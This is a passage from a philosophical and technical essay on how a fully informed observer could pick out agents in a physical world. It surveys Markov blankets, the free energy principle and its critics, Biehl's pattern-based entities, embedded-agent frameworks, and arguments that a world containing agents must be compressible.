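The complaint about time matters less to a demon that sees the whole history, since applying the same list at another moment only changes which moment counts as time zero. The second complaint is harder to answer. Soulas and colleagues have shown that H and ψ provide enough reference points to specify a division, but the information about which division to choose comes from the list. A physical principle that produced the list, or made it unnecessary, would supply that information instead. They say their theorem opens the way to a search for more meaningful conditions.

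Stoica allows for a weaker thesis, that H and ψ determine only the form of the laws. Cotler, Penington and Ranard's theorem fits this thesis well. The demon can learn from the theorem that the world consists of parts that interact a few at a time, and how they interact, but not what any of the parts are doing.

### Whether the demon can find an agent

Suppose that in one division a subsystem has a model of its surroundings and uses it to act. A rotation that leaves the Hamiltonian unchanged gives another division with the same laws, but the state of the world looks different in it. This second division may contain no agent, or an agent with different beliefs and different surroundings. The demon cannot work out which division to use from energies and amplitudes alone. The difficulty resembles Newman's, except that the freedom is now in how the parts are chosen.

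The defences against Putnam's rock do not rule out a rotated division. Its parts obey the same laws as the original parts, so they meet Chalmers's demand for correct behaviour in other circumstances, and they are just as separate from one another. Description length does not rule it out either, because each division takes equally many numbers to describe when starting from the other.

One response is to accept all the divisions. Adil, Rudolph and colleagues (2024), in *A Search for Classical Subsystems in Quantum Worlds*, look for several divisions with classical parts under one fixed Hamiltonian. If all these divisions are real, one state vector may contain many sets of agents, each with its own environment. The demon could then find agents, but it could not count them without a rule for counting divisions.

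It could also add the correct division to its starting assumptions, which would then state that something exists and has these parts, not only that something exists. Textbook quantum theory in effect does this. Stoica's version of the demon, which he calls the "Schrödinger daemon", can read everything about the world from the state only if it also knows which operators represent which physical properties.

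A less demanding option is to choose the division that gives the world's history the shortest description. A history that begins with unentangled parts and develops simple correlations should be shorter to describe than one in which everything is entangled from the start. Stoica's argument shows that this rule cannot fix the date, but the demon does not need the date. Neither side has proved whether the rule would leave anything else undetermined.

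## Telling the agent from its environment

Even if the demon knows how the world divides into parts, it still has to work out which parts make up an agent. Rocks, flames and gliders also persist, so persistence alone does not identify one. An agent also models its surroundings and acts on them, so it must have a boundary, which is whatever separates the states we count as the agent's from those we count as the environment's. Dividing the world into grid cells, particles or quantum subsystems does not supply this boundary, since an agent usually consists of many such parts and may replace them.

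### Markov blankets

The best-known way to draw the boundary uses probabilities. A set of variables B is a Markov blanket between an inside I and an outside E if I and E are independent for anyone who already knows B:

p(I, E | B) = p(I | B) p(E | B).

For example, suppose the outside is a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A wall copies it with an error rate of 10%, and the inside copies the wall with the same error rate. The inside then matches the outside 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so looking at the inside reveals something about the outside. But someone who already knows the state of the wall learns nothing more about the outside by looking at the inside, so the wall is a Markov blanket.

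Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in 1988 for Bayesian networks, diagrams in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables that directly depend on it. A variable's blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. The other parents are included because knowing a common effect, which statisticians call a collider, can make independent causes dependent. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but anyone who learns that the coins match can infer one result from the other.

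In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), the neuroscientist Karl Friston, writing with Da Costa and Parr, defines a thing as anything that has a Markov blanket. They divide the blanket into sensory states, which the internal states do not directly influence, and active states, which the external states do not directly influence. In a bacterium, the cell surface is sensory, the protein filaments beneath it are active, and the rest of the cell is internal.

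In Friston's free energy principle, each state of the blanket has a corresponding average internal state and a probability distribution over external states. Pairing the two lets us treat the internal state as a belief about the outside. According to the principle, if a thing with a blanket keeps a statistically steady state while matter and energy flow through it, its internal states change as though they were updating such beliefs by Bayesian inference.

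If this were right, shminux would not need the extra premise that some persistent structures are agents, at least as far as modelling is concerned. Every persistent thing with a boundary would contain something like a model of its surroundings, including many things that nobody regards as agents. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) treats a cup's wall, rim and handle as its Markov blanket, though it considers the blanket of the person holding the cup a different kind of boundary.

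### Influence and independence

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that work on the principle had used two different definitions of a blanket:

- The flow condition concerns direct influence. External states do not directly affect how internal and active states change, and internal states do not directly affect how external and sensory states change.
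- The independence condition concerns the system's long-run probabilities. Internal and external states are independent given the state of the blanket at the same moment.

They proved that neither condition implies the other. A modified wall example shows how the flow condition can hold without the independence condition. Suppose the outside bit hardly ever changes. At each step, the wall takes a new reading of it, with a 10% chance of error, and the inside copies the wall's previous reading. All influence still passes through the wall, but the inside holds an earlier reading that the wall has replaced, and this gives further evidence about the outside. If the wall now reads 1, the probability that the outside is 1 is 90%. That rises to about 98.8% if the inside also holds a 1, and falls to 50% if the inside holds a 0.

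Useful memories work in the same way. A squirrel's memory of where it buried a nut carries information about the ground that its eyes and skin currently do not. Under the independence condition, the inside of a thing cannot carry information about its surroundings that its blanket lacks at the same moment, so the condition excludes the kind of structure the demon is looking for. One could use the blanket's whole history instead of its present state, but that requires an order of events.

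Biehl and colleagues also found a fault in the step from blankets to beliefs. The free energy in Friston's principle is

F = −ln p + D,

where p is the probability of the present internal and blanket states, and D measures how far the belief assigned to the internal state is from the correct distribution over external states. The system's average motion depends on the slope of −ln p. To describe the same motion with F instead, D must have no slope in the internal and active states. Biehl and colleagues gave a counterexample in which no belief that depends only on the internal state meets this requirement. Even where one does, a D without a slope need not be zero, so the belief could remain equally wrong throughout. They concluded that the interpretation as Bayesian inference lacked sufficient justification, but left open whether somebody could repair the argument.

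Friston and colleagues replied that some of these observations were correct but none undermined the principle. They agreed that the two conditions are generally independent, and said that the principle applies only where both hold, which the early papers had not made explicit. They called the possible gap between belief and truth unremarkable, since it is only the difference between approximate and exact inference. This reply saves the principle by narrowing it, so the demon can no longer conclude that a structure models its surroundings just because all influence passes through its surface.

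### Blankets in the model and in the world

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues object to inferring real boundaries from statistics. They distinguish Pearl blankets, which are properties of a scientist's model, from Friston blankets, which are boundaries in the world, such as a membrane through which an organism senses and acts. Two scientists who model the same cell with different variables may get different Pearl blankets. The paper argues that this leaves Friston's followers with a dilemma. The mathematics of Pearl blankets is sound but does not settle where organisms or minds end, while Friston blankets require further metaphysical premises, and any conclusions about real boundaries then depend mostly on those premises.

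The demon avoids part of this problem because its description leaves out no variables. But it can still describe the same world with different sets of variables, each with its own blankets, and its complete knowledge does not determine which set to use.

The argument drew many replies. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) replaces the sharp distinction between the two readings with a continuum. *There is no "inference within a model"* is more sceptical than Bruineberg and colleagues, and argues that neither kind of blanket is the right tool for deciding whether minds extend beyond the head.

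Other critics have argued that some interesting systems have no Markov blanket. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) answers that as the number of dimensions in a system grows, the probability of finding a blanket between two subsets approaches one. This result concerns "soft" blankets, which let some dependence through. Soft blankets are easier to find but less useful for picking out agents, because nearly every large system has them and someone has to decide how much dependence is acceptable.

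### Spots and gliders

*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026) tested the independence condition on simulated structures that behave a little like organisms. In the Gray–Scott model, two chemicals spread across a surface and react, forming spots that grow, divide, compete for one of the chemicals and die. Pearson compared the concentration in the core of each spot with the concentration in a ring just outside it, using about 96,000 observations. The candidate blanket was the net flow of the two chemicals across the spot's edge.

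The inside and outside shared 0.075 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Conditioning on the flow should have reduced this to nearly zero, but it rose to 0.130. The flow depends on the difference in concentration between the two sides, so it is a collider. If the flow is known and the inside concentration is high, the outside concentration must be high too. Conditioning on the concentrations at the edge reduced the shared information only to 0.061 nats.

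A band of the surrounding field about as thick as a spot's radius did screen off what lay beyond it, but it would have worked equally well around a patch with no spot in it. Pearson points out that any field with short-range interactions would do this, so the result is not evidence that the spots infer anything. An edge that looks like an obvious boundary failed the test, although the test used average concentrations, so some other division of the full state might still work.

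Gliders pose a further problem because they move. In the Game of Life, a cell's next state depends only on the cell and its eight neighbours. A border two cells wide around any square therefore satisfies the flow condition, whether the square contains a glider or is empty. The border's inner ring touches no cell beyond the border, so its cells can be the active states. The outer ring touches no cell in the square, so its cells can be the sensory states. After twelve steps, a glider has moved three cells diagonally and occupies none of the cells in the three-by-three square where it started, so a fixed border identifies a place rather than the glider. The demon could move the border with the glider, but only if it can already recognise the glider at every step.

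Collisions make it harder to tell an agent from its environment. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, notes that many methods identify structures at one time step and then have to match them with structures at the next. When two gliders collide and one emerges, these methods cannot determine whether it is one of the original two. Biehl finds the same problem in Friston's 2013 account of a living organism as something with a Markov blanket.

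### Entities as patterns

Biehl traces the trouble to treating an entity as a set of variables. A variable such as the colour of a particular cell exists in every possible history of the grid, whether or not a glider ever reaches it. A glider moves from one set of cells to another, and in some histories it does not exist at all. Biehl therefore treats entities as spatiotemporal patterns. A pattern fixes the values of any selection of variables, which can be at any places and times. "Cell 5 is black at step 1 and cell 6 is black at step 2" is a small pattern, and a glider's whole lifetime is a larger one. Because the pattern already extends over time, there is no need to match up its stages.

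There are far too many patterns for all of them to be entities. Ten binary cells followed for ten steps give 100 variables. A pattern can set each variable to 0 or 1 or leave it out, so there are 3<sup>100</sup> patterns, or about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>. Biehl proposes that every part of an entity should make every other part more probable. For instance, parts of living organisms occur far less often on their own than as parts of whole organisms.

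The measure of this is complete local integration. For a pattern x, consider every way of cutting it into two or more parts x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>k</sub>, and take the lowest value of a logarithm:

CLI(x) = min log<sub>2</sub> [ p(x) / (p(x<sub>1</sub>) × … × p(x<sub>k</sub>)) ].

The fraction compares the probability of the whole pattern with what it would be if the parts were independent. Biehl counts the pattern as an entity if the result is above zero.

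If two fair bits always agree, the pattern in which both are 1 has probability ½, and so does each of its parts. The pattern can be cut in only one way, into its two bits, and this cut gives log<sub>2</sub> [½ / (½ × ½)] = log<sub>2</sub> 2 = 1 bit. If the two bits are independent, the whole pattern has probability ¼, and the result is log<sub>2</sub> [¼ / (½ × ½)] = log<sub>2</sub> 1 = 0 bits.

Adding a third bit shows why Biehl takes the minimum. If the first two bits always agree and the third is independent, the pattern 111 has probability ¼. Cutting it into three single bits gives log<sub>2</sub> [¼ / ⅛] = 1 bit, which suggests a unified whole. But separating only the third bit gives log<sub>2</sub> [¼ / (½ × ½)] = 0. The minimum is therefore 0, so the third bit does not become part of an entity.

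Unlike a Markov blanket, the measure can give different results for different values of the same variables. Suppose two fair bits agree 90% of the time. The pattern 11 has probability 0.45 and an integration of about 0.85 bits, so it is an entity. The pattern 01 has probability 0.05 and an integration of about −2.3 bits, so it is not. Similarly, the cells in a glider's path can contain an entity in one history but not in another.

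Since the ideal code for a pattern with probability p is −log<sub>2</sub> p bits long, the measure is also the number of bits saved by encoding the whole at once instead of in parts. It therefore resembles Müller's test for Boltzmann brains, but it covers every possible cut, not just the one between a brain and its surroundings.

The measure is hard to compute and counts too many patterns as entities. A glider has five live cells at each step, so over four steps they involve twenty variables, which can be divided into groups in about 52 trillion ways. Biehl accepts that large systems will need approximations. A single bit that starts at random and never changes forms an entity with 1 bit of integration, but so does the pattern of its values at steps 1 and 3 only, so one unchanging thing produces many overlapping entities. Biehl also points out that soap bubbles meet the criterion, so the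 demon can use it to identify things, but not to tell which of them are agents.

### Perception and action for patterns

Biehl adopts a definition of an agent as an entity that perceives, acts and pursues goals. It is not obvious that a pattern can do any of these, because everything that happens in it is already part of its description. Biehl and Polani solve this in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (2017) by comparing the pattern with entities in other possible histories.

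An entity acts at time t if some possible history contains another entity that meets three requirements:

1. It occupies the same variables at time t.
2. Its environment at time t is identical.
3. It differs from the original entity at time t + 1.

A glider meets this definition if we count the empty cells in its square as part of it. The same square, in the same surroundings at time t, could have held a glider heading the opposite way, and the two would look different one step later. An observer in the environment could not tell which glider was there, and so could not predict the next step. The entities may differ in their values or in which cells they occupy. Differences in which cells they occupy include growth and movement, which a model with a fixed set of variables for the agent leaves out.

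Biehl and Polani define perception by taking all entities that have the same past up to time t and grouping the possible environments at time t by the probabilities they give to those entities' futures. Environments that give the same probabilities count as the same perception. A thermostat that responds only to whether the room is above or below 20°C has two perceptions, however many temperatures the room can have. For a glider, all environments in which the nearby cells are empty have the same effect on its next step. In general, the definition requires that the environments can occur together with the entity and that the entity's possible futures exclude one another. When the agent is a fixed set of variables, the definition reduces to the usual definition of perception.

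On this account, even a random bit that never changes counts as acting. If it stays 1, there is another possible history in which it stays 0 in the same surroundings. Biehl and Polani acknowledge a similar problem with purely random events, which are unpredictable but which nobody would call an agent's actions. They expect the choice of entities to exclude some of these cases and a requirement of goal-directedness to exclude others. Neither they nor Biehl's thesis gives a formal definition of goal-directedness, so an unchanging bit still passes every test they have defined.

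### When the environment computes the agent

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring approached the problem from the other side. They assumed that there is an agent and removed everything that separated it from the world. Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), first let the environment overwrite the agent's program and memory, while a separate machine still ran the program. Then they removed that machine, so that the environment also carries out the agent's computations. Actions and observations disappear as separate items, and what remains is a sequence π<sub>1</sub>, π<sub>2</sub>, π<sub>3</sub>, … of states of the agent. The value of a sequence so far is

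V(π<sub>1</sub>…π<sub>t</sub>) = Σ ρ(π<sub>t+1</sub> | π<sub>1</sub>…π<sub>t</sub>) [γ<sub>t+1</sub> u(π<sub>1</sub>…π<sub>t+1</sub>) + V(π<sub>1</sub>…π<sub>t+1</sub>)],

where the sum runs over all possible next states. The function ρ gives the probability that the environment produces each of them, u measures how good the history is, and γ sets how much each time step counts. The best agent is the initial program π<sub>1</sub>, up to some maximum length, that has the highest value.

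One example is set in the Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells that contains a special pattern, its "heart", and u is 1 for as long as the heart survives. Gliders from outside can destroy the heart, so the best starting square is the one whose heart has the longest expected lifetime. Such a square may have to detect and avoid gliders without explicit instructions to do so.

The designer draws the boundary at the first step by choosing the square. Orseau and Ring say this boundary may blur or vanish as soon as the agent and environment interact. From then on, π<sub>t</sub> is only the part of the world on which u is evaluated, which may be the whole world. They list "Who is the agent?" and "What is an agent?" among the questions people can discuss in their framework, but they do not answer them.

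Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the framework's few assumptions let it express any way of embedding an agent in a world, but also leave it with no way to calculate ρ, because it assumes nothing about what the agent observes. Orseau and Ring themselves write that they lack insight into ρ. Hibbard instead proposes an agent that learns a model of its own past results and uses it to estimate the value of its next action. All of this agent's quantities are computable, at least in principle, but it again has sets of possible observations and actions, which bring back the boundary that Orseau and Ring had removed.

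### Two proposals from 2026

In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, Tsiokos (2026) argues that a stable thing must exist before anyone can ask whether it makes a difference. The paper uses "agenthood" for the existence of such a thing and "agency" for its ability to make a difference. The test case is a small simulated world in which a system moves around a ring, is damaged at random and uses a limited budget for repairs. Its states divide into an inside, a boundary and an outside.

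To count as an agent, a system must pass two tests. It must be able to stay within a set of safe states, whatever random events occur, using only actions it has the resources for. It must also behave like an object under a coarse description that leaves out the damage. To check this, Tsiokos starts from all the hidden states that fit a coarse label, finds the most common label two steps later, and repeats the procedure from that label. The description passes if the label no longer changes. Every label passed this test with repairs and failed without them. In a related comparison where actions used up resources, removing repairs left no set of states in which the system could be sure of staying safe.

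Agency then depends on how many bits of information the system's choice of actions can convey to the outside. A system with only one available action scores 0 even if it moves, which fits the ordinary view that a rolling stone is not an agent. The score also depends on where the modeller draws the system's boundary. Suppose a clock outside the system determines what happens next, and the system's own actions have no effect. If the modeller wrongly treats the clock's setting as the system's choice, the system seems to have 1 bit of control instead of 0.

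Tsiokos thus needs the boundary before measuring agency, whereas Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, looks for it by optimisation. In Fagan's model, the inside and outside affect each other only through sets of variables called ports. Given the present states of the inside and the outside's port, the rest of the present outside makes no difference to the inside's next state. Fagan calls the ports a Markov blanket, but this requirement resembles Biehl and colleagues' flow condition, so it allows the inside to have memories.

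Many boundaries meet this requirement. Fagan selects the one that gives the most goal-directed work for each unit of information the system irreversibly processes, and also for each unit it preserves. In an invented example of the first measure, the best boundary for a bacterium is its own surface, which gives 12 units of work for 6 nats of irreversible processing, or 2 per nat. A wider boundary that includes some of the surrounding water adds fluctuations that serve no purpose, and might give 12 units for 8 nats, or 1.5 per nat. A narrower one that excludes the bacterium's flagella might give 6 units for 5 nats, or 1.2 per nat.

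The weakness of Fagan's approach is that it judges whether work is useful against goals specified from outside, and a different goal could favour a different boundary. Biehl hoped to identify entities first and look for their goals afterwards, but Fagan needs the goals to find the entity. The two quantities Fagan wants to maximise might also favour different boundaries. Tsiokos avoids goals, but has to choose which states are safe, which details to ignore and how far ahead to look, and accepts that the results depend on these choices.

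In *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) at first let the observer choose the boundary. They suggest that future work check whether a result holds across all plausible boundaries, which would be evidence that the agent is not just a product of the observer's choice. López-Díaz and Gershenson doubt that an organism has a single boundary. They describe nested and partly overlapping blankets, each belonging to a process that helps maintain the organism.

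### What each account takes for granted

| Account | What marks off the agent | What the account presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Friston and colleagues | States that make the inside and outside independent | Variables, time, random noise, a steady-state probability distribution |
| Biehl; Biehl and Polani | A pattern whose parts make one another more probable | Variables, a network of dependencies, a probability distribution; also time steps for perception and action |
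| Orseau and Ring | A starting program of limited length | Time steps, a probability distribution over next states, a measure of value |
| Tsiokos | A stable system whose choices affect the outside | A finite set of states, time steps, transition probabilities, actions and their costs, a definition of safety |
| Fagan | The boundary with the most goal-directed work per unit of information | Time, space, microscopic dynamics, conserved quantities, goals |

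Cartesian frames describe an agent by the options open to it. They start from possible worlds instead of variables, but take the options as given. Of the accounts in the table, complete local integration comes closest to shminux's starting point. Biehl defines it for Bayesian networks in general, including those that don't represent time or space, so the demon could look for entities before deriving either.

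The demon would still need probabilities, because if it considers only the actual world, every pattern in that world and every part of a pattern has probability 1. The integration is then log<sub>2</sub> 1 = 0 throughout, and the world contains no entities. The demon could instead use Kolmogorov complexity and count the bits that a joint description of a pattern saves over separate descriptions of its parts. This would work for a single world, but for small patterns the result would again depend on the choice of language.

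## Why a world with agents must be compressible

shminux's central inference is that a world with agents must be predictable from inside, and therefore lossily compressible. With its unstated premises added, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some structures in the world are agents, and they persist.
2. They persist by using a model of the world.
3. The model fits inside them, and they are a very small part of the world.
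4. So the world is lossily compressible, because a far smaller description keeps some useful features of it.

The physicist James Hartle reached a similar conclusion from cosmology in *Why Our Universe Is Comprehensible* (2016). He discusses systems that gather information about their surroundings, use regularities in it to update a model, and act on the model's predictions. People, bacteria and thermostats are all examples. A frog catching a fly relies on a crude and probably innate version of Newton's laws, and on facts about flies, such as their tendency to be near ponds. Hartle argues that such systems could not exist without regularities of this kind. He takes quantum theory and a fixed spacetime for granted, whereas shminux wants to reach the same conclusion before introducing either.

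### A world of copied cells

Suppose a world consists of 1,000 cells, each containing 0 or 1. A hidden toss of a fair coin sets a value, and each cell independently has a 90% chance of copying it correctly. An agent that stores the content of one cell can use it to guess any other. Two cells have an 81% chance of both being correct and a 1% chance of both being wrong, so they match 82% of the time. If the cells were independent coin tosses, the stored cell would match another 50% of the time.

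Storing three cells and predicting their majority value raises the success rate to about 88%. The rate cannot exceed 90% for cells the agent has not seen, because each has its own 10% chance of error. An exact record of this world takes about 470 bits, but the hidden value, a single bit, contains all the information that some cells can provide about the others.

Every world, even one of pure chance, is lossily compressible to some degree, so the argument's conclusion has to be about how much a small description keeps. In a world of 1,000 independent cells, one bit that records the more common value matches about 51.3% of them on average. In the world of copied cells, the same bit matches about 90%. Matching 82% of the independent cells would take at least 320 bits, chosen after looking at all the cells.

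### Persisting without a model

A salt crystal can last for millions of years without modelling anything. It still makes the world slightly more compressible, because its atoms repeat one arrangement and the demon need only describe that arrangement once. This partly supports shminux's shorter argument from persistence directly to compressibility. But this compressibility comes from order within the crystal, which may be unrelated to anything outside it.

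In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed that a regulator, something that keeps a system within desired limits, can do this well only if it is a model of that system. Their well-known theorem seems to show that agents, at least, need models, but Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the proof covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. Researchers in artificial life have also built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model.

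Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that covers every good regulator but uses a weaker notion of a model. An observer first chooses a set of good states, such as those in which a room is between 19°C and 25°C. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty set R of joint states of agent and environment lies inside the good set, and the two never leave R once they are in it. The observer can then interpret each agent state as a belief about the environment, and these beliefs change consistently as the agent receives input. For example, the observer can read an agent state as the belief that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with that agent state.

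By this definition, even the crystal has a model. If "good" means staying intact, and the crystal stays intact in all mild conditions, its state represents the belief that conditions are mild in some way. Virgo and colleagues accept that a model may be trivial, and say that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent. Their theorem cannot support the inference that a world with agents is compressible, because a model that rules nothing out fits a random environment as well as an orderly one.

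Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, obtain a more informative model by assuming a more capable agent. Their agent observes the full state of a finite environment and receives goals made up of as many as n sub-goals in sequence. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, and infer from its choice which one is more likely to succeed. Enough of these choices reveal the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

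√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is ½ and the agent always does as well as possible, the error is at most 0.1 for n = 51 and at most 0.01 for n = 5,001. Even an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate must have a model accurate to about 0.03 if it can handle 5,001 sub-goals. The model may still omit details, since the theorem allows large relative errors in the probabilities of rare events.

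Richens and colleagues also studied agents that are optimal only for goals they must reach with their next action. They proved that nobody can learn anything about these probabilities from such an agent's choices. A bacterium that follows a sugar gradient seems closer to this kind of agent than to one that plans thousands of steps ahead. The premise that agents use models is therefore well supported for agents with many long-term goals, but an agent could persist without long-term goals.

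### Parts that are as large as the whole

In an infinite world, a part can contain as much as the whole. For example, the Thue–Morse sequence begins 0110100110010110, and if we keep only the first digit, the third, the fifth and so on, we get the entire sequence again. This doesn't contradict the claim that a world with agents must be compressible, because a short rule generates the sequence, which makes it compressible.

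But a vanishingly small part of a world can also contain a perfect copy of the whole, even when that world is almost incompressible. For example, each digit of an infinite sequence could be set by a coin toss, except that digit 2 copies digit 1, digit 4 copies digit 2, digit 8 copies digit 3, and so on, with digit 2<sup>n</sup> copying digit n. The digits at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on then reproduce the whole sequence in order, which makes them an exact model of this world. Only nineteen of the first million digits are copies, so the copying saves only about nineteen bits across those million digits.

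The argument can avoid this counterexample by requiring agents to be finite. The copy of digit 100 is at position 2<sup>100</sup>, which is more than 10<sup>30</sup>, so any finite stretch of the sequence contains copies of very few digits. A finite agent has to leave out nearly all of an infinite world, unless the world is regular enough for a finite description to cover it.

### Order only where the agent lives

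A finite agent needs order only in the part of the world that affects it. Suppose the 1,000 copied cells are part of a world of a million cells, where the other 999,000 are set by independent coin tosses. A copied cell still matches a randomly chosen cell in its group 82% of the time, but it matches a randomly chosen cell in the whole world only 50.03% of the time. If nothing outside the group affects the agent, it can do just as well in this world as in the smaller one. The agent's existence therefore implies only that the part of the world that affects it is compressible.

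Hartle does not expect agents everywhere in our universe either. The early universe was highly regular, with deviations from uniformity of only about one part in 100,000, but too featureless for any system to benefit from gathering information. In the distant future, when the stars have died out, the universe will again lack the necessary complexity. Agents need regularities to exploit, some randomness to evolve, and surroundings varied enough for them to benefit from using what they know.

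The toy world illustrates why agents need variety. If the hidden value were always 1, an agent could have the guess "1" built in and would gain nothing by looking at a cell. Because the value can be 0 or 1, looking at a cell improves the agent's guesses. Therefore, even if agents require a compressible world, compressibility alone is not enough for them to exist.

### Predicting a world from inside

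A world may follow a short rule and still be hard to predict from inside. Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find its state after, say, a million steps than to carry out all of them. A computer inside such a world runs on the world's own steps, so it cannot work out the world's exact future before that future arrives.

It may still be able to predict coarse features. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this on the 256 elementary cellular automata in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. Each automaton is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single symbol, and looked for a new rule that applied to the symbols alone. This rule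 had to give the same result as running the original automaton and then replacing the blocks.

They found such rules for 240 of the 256 automata. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. If we divide its cells into blocks of three and write 1 for a block of three 1s and 0 for any other block, three steps of rule 146 correspond to one step of the much simpler rule 128. Under rule 128, a 0 stays 0 and a 1 stays 1 only if both its neighbours are 1, so a run of 1s loses one symbol at each end at every step. An observer who sees a run of 99 1s in the block description, with a 0 at either end, knows without any simulation that it will be gone after 50 steps of rule 128, or 150 steps of rule 146.

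Some of these predictions would be of little use to most agents. Rule 110 can carry out any computation and is known to be irreducible, but it never produces the sequence 01010. An observer who asks only whether a block of five cells contains this sequence can therefore correctly predict "no" at every later step. Israeli and Goldenfeld found no coarse rule for the other sixteen automata, and could not tell whether none exists or whether they lacked the computing power to find one.

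Computational irreducibility thus prevents a part from predicting the whole exactly, but shminux's argument requires only that some coarse features be both predictable and useful to the agent. The automata show that a feature can be predictable without being useful.

### Maps that leave things out

John Wentworth's essay *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* treats this as a problem of abstraction, which it defines as throwing away information while keeping the ability to make reliable predictions about some aspects of a system. A street map of New York leaves out potholes, water mains and the fronts of buildings, but it still shows how to get from Times Square to the Met. Similarly, a few quantities such as average energy and number of particles can be used to predict the pressure of a gas.

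Wentworth argues that an embedded agent needs abstraction because its map is smaller than the territory. He allows an exception for territories symmetric enough to have a perfect short description, but he does not expect the real world to be one. The task is then to find the smallest map that correctly answers a given class of questions about a territory. A street map is useless to someone looking for a water main, so whether the world is usefully compressible depends on the questions an agent has to answer.

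A map inside the territory can also make its own predictions false. If a traffic map shows that one route is clear, drivers will crowd onto it. Wentworth suggests having the map send drivers along different routes at random. If two routes are equally good, a map that sends half the drivers along each can correctly predict equal traffic on both. Some parts of the world respond to predictions about them, so internal predictability cannot extend to everything.

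### What "useful" and "used" could mean

shminux requires the compressed description to be useful and the agent to use it, but leaves the meaning of both words open. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, offer a possible definition. They call information semantic if a system needs it to maintain its own existence. To find out whether it does, they compare what actually happens with what would happen if someone scrambled the correlations between the system and its environment.

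For example, suppose an agent in the world of copied cells survives only if it correctly guesses the content of one particular cell. If it stores the content of another cell and bases its guess on that, it survives 82% of the time. Scrambling the correlation between the stored content and the cell it must guess lowers this to 50%. A second agent stores the same information but always guesses 1. It survives half the time with or without the scrambling, so it does not use the information.

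Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure a system's viability at a later time τ by its negative entropy, −S(X<sub>τ</sub>), where X<sub>τ</sub> is the system's state at that time. The reason is that very few arrangements of an organism's atoms are alive. For the bacterium *E. coli*, they cite an estimate of about one in 2<sup>46,000,000</sup>. A system with high entropy is therefore very unlikely to be in one of the living arrangements. The value of the information is the viability that scrambling destroys:

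ΔV = S(X<sub>τ</sub> after scrambling) − S(X<sub>τ</sub> without scrambling).

Swapping rocks between fields makes almost no difference to how many have crumbled after a year. Moving a hurricane to another area with warm water and cool air makes little difference to it after an hour, even though it depends on a constant flow of energy. But a bird that has hidden food and remembers where is more likely to die within a year if someone moves it to a different forest.

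Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble only part of the information to find out how much of it matters. In one simulation, food is in one of five places in a row, and an agent in the middle knows which one, which amounts to log<sub>2</sub> 5, or about 2.32 bits. The agent can eat food that is at most one place away, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in one of the three middle places. That amounts to about 1.37 bits, and scrambling the rest does not affect the agent's survival.

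The definition does not assume an internal model, so it avoids the dispute about whether simple agents have one. It also allows for error, because information can have negative value. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it, for example, would do better without that information.

The results depend on where the system ends and the environment begins, how long to wait, how likely each starting state is, and how to measure viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the first three to maximise semantic information, which might pick out agents automatically. They acknowledge a drawback of measuring viability by entropy, which is that a human who turned into a rhinoceros would still have low entropy. *A Role for Bottom-Up Synthetic Cells in the Internet of Bio-Nano Things?* describes a version that measures success at a set task instead of survival, for laboratory-made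 cells that are not alive. Applying the test to the demon raises a more basic difficulty, because the test requires time and a range of possible cases, and shminux's argument has not introduced either.

### How much compressibility follows

Semantic information makes the argument more precise. If scrambling harms an agent, the agent and its surroundings must have been correlated, so describing them together takes fewer bits than describing them separately, as in Müller's test for Boltzmann brains. In the example with five places, the saving is at least 1.37 bits.

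This does not yet show that the surroundings are compressible on their own. A bird could hide its seeds in randomly chosen places, and a list of those places might have no shorter description. Its memory helps because the seeds stay where they are, so the forest in winter resembles the forest in autumn. The bird therefore depends on a regularity between earlier and later states of the forest. The argument does show that this kind of regularity is necessary, since a memory would be useless if later states of the surroundings were unrelated to earlier ones.

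The saving may be very small, however. One bit can keep an animal alive if it has to choose between two places to look for food. shminux concludes that the world is extremely compressible, but this requires an agent that uses a small model successfully in many different situations, not just any agent. Such an agent is closer to the general agents that Richens and colleagues describe.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure also doesn't capture what shminux means by a law. Every *E. coli* bacterium has roughly the same built-in rule for finding sugar. If the rule is the same in all of them, swapping bacteria between environments doesn't change it, so it adds nothing to the measured correlation. Scrambling measures the value of a bacterium's current information about where the sugar is, but not the value of the rule that turns this information into movement. Measuring the rule's value would require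 varying the rule, as in the comparison with the mutant that swims away from food. Such rules come from evolution, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert deliberately leave out. *The Natural Philosophy of Economic Information* proposes combining their measure with an evolutionary account.

### Laws for a bacterium and laws for a physicist

If laws are compressions that fit inside agents, then shminux's bacterium and physicist have different laws, though those laws are supposed to be compatible.

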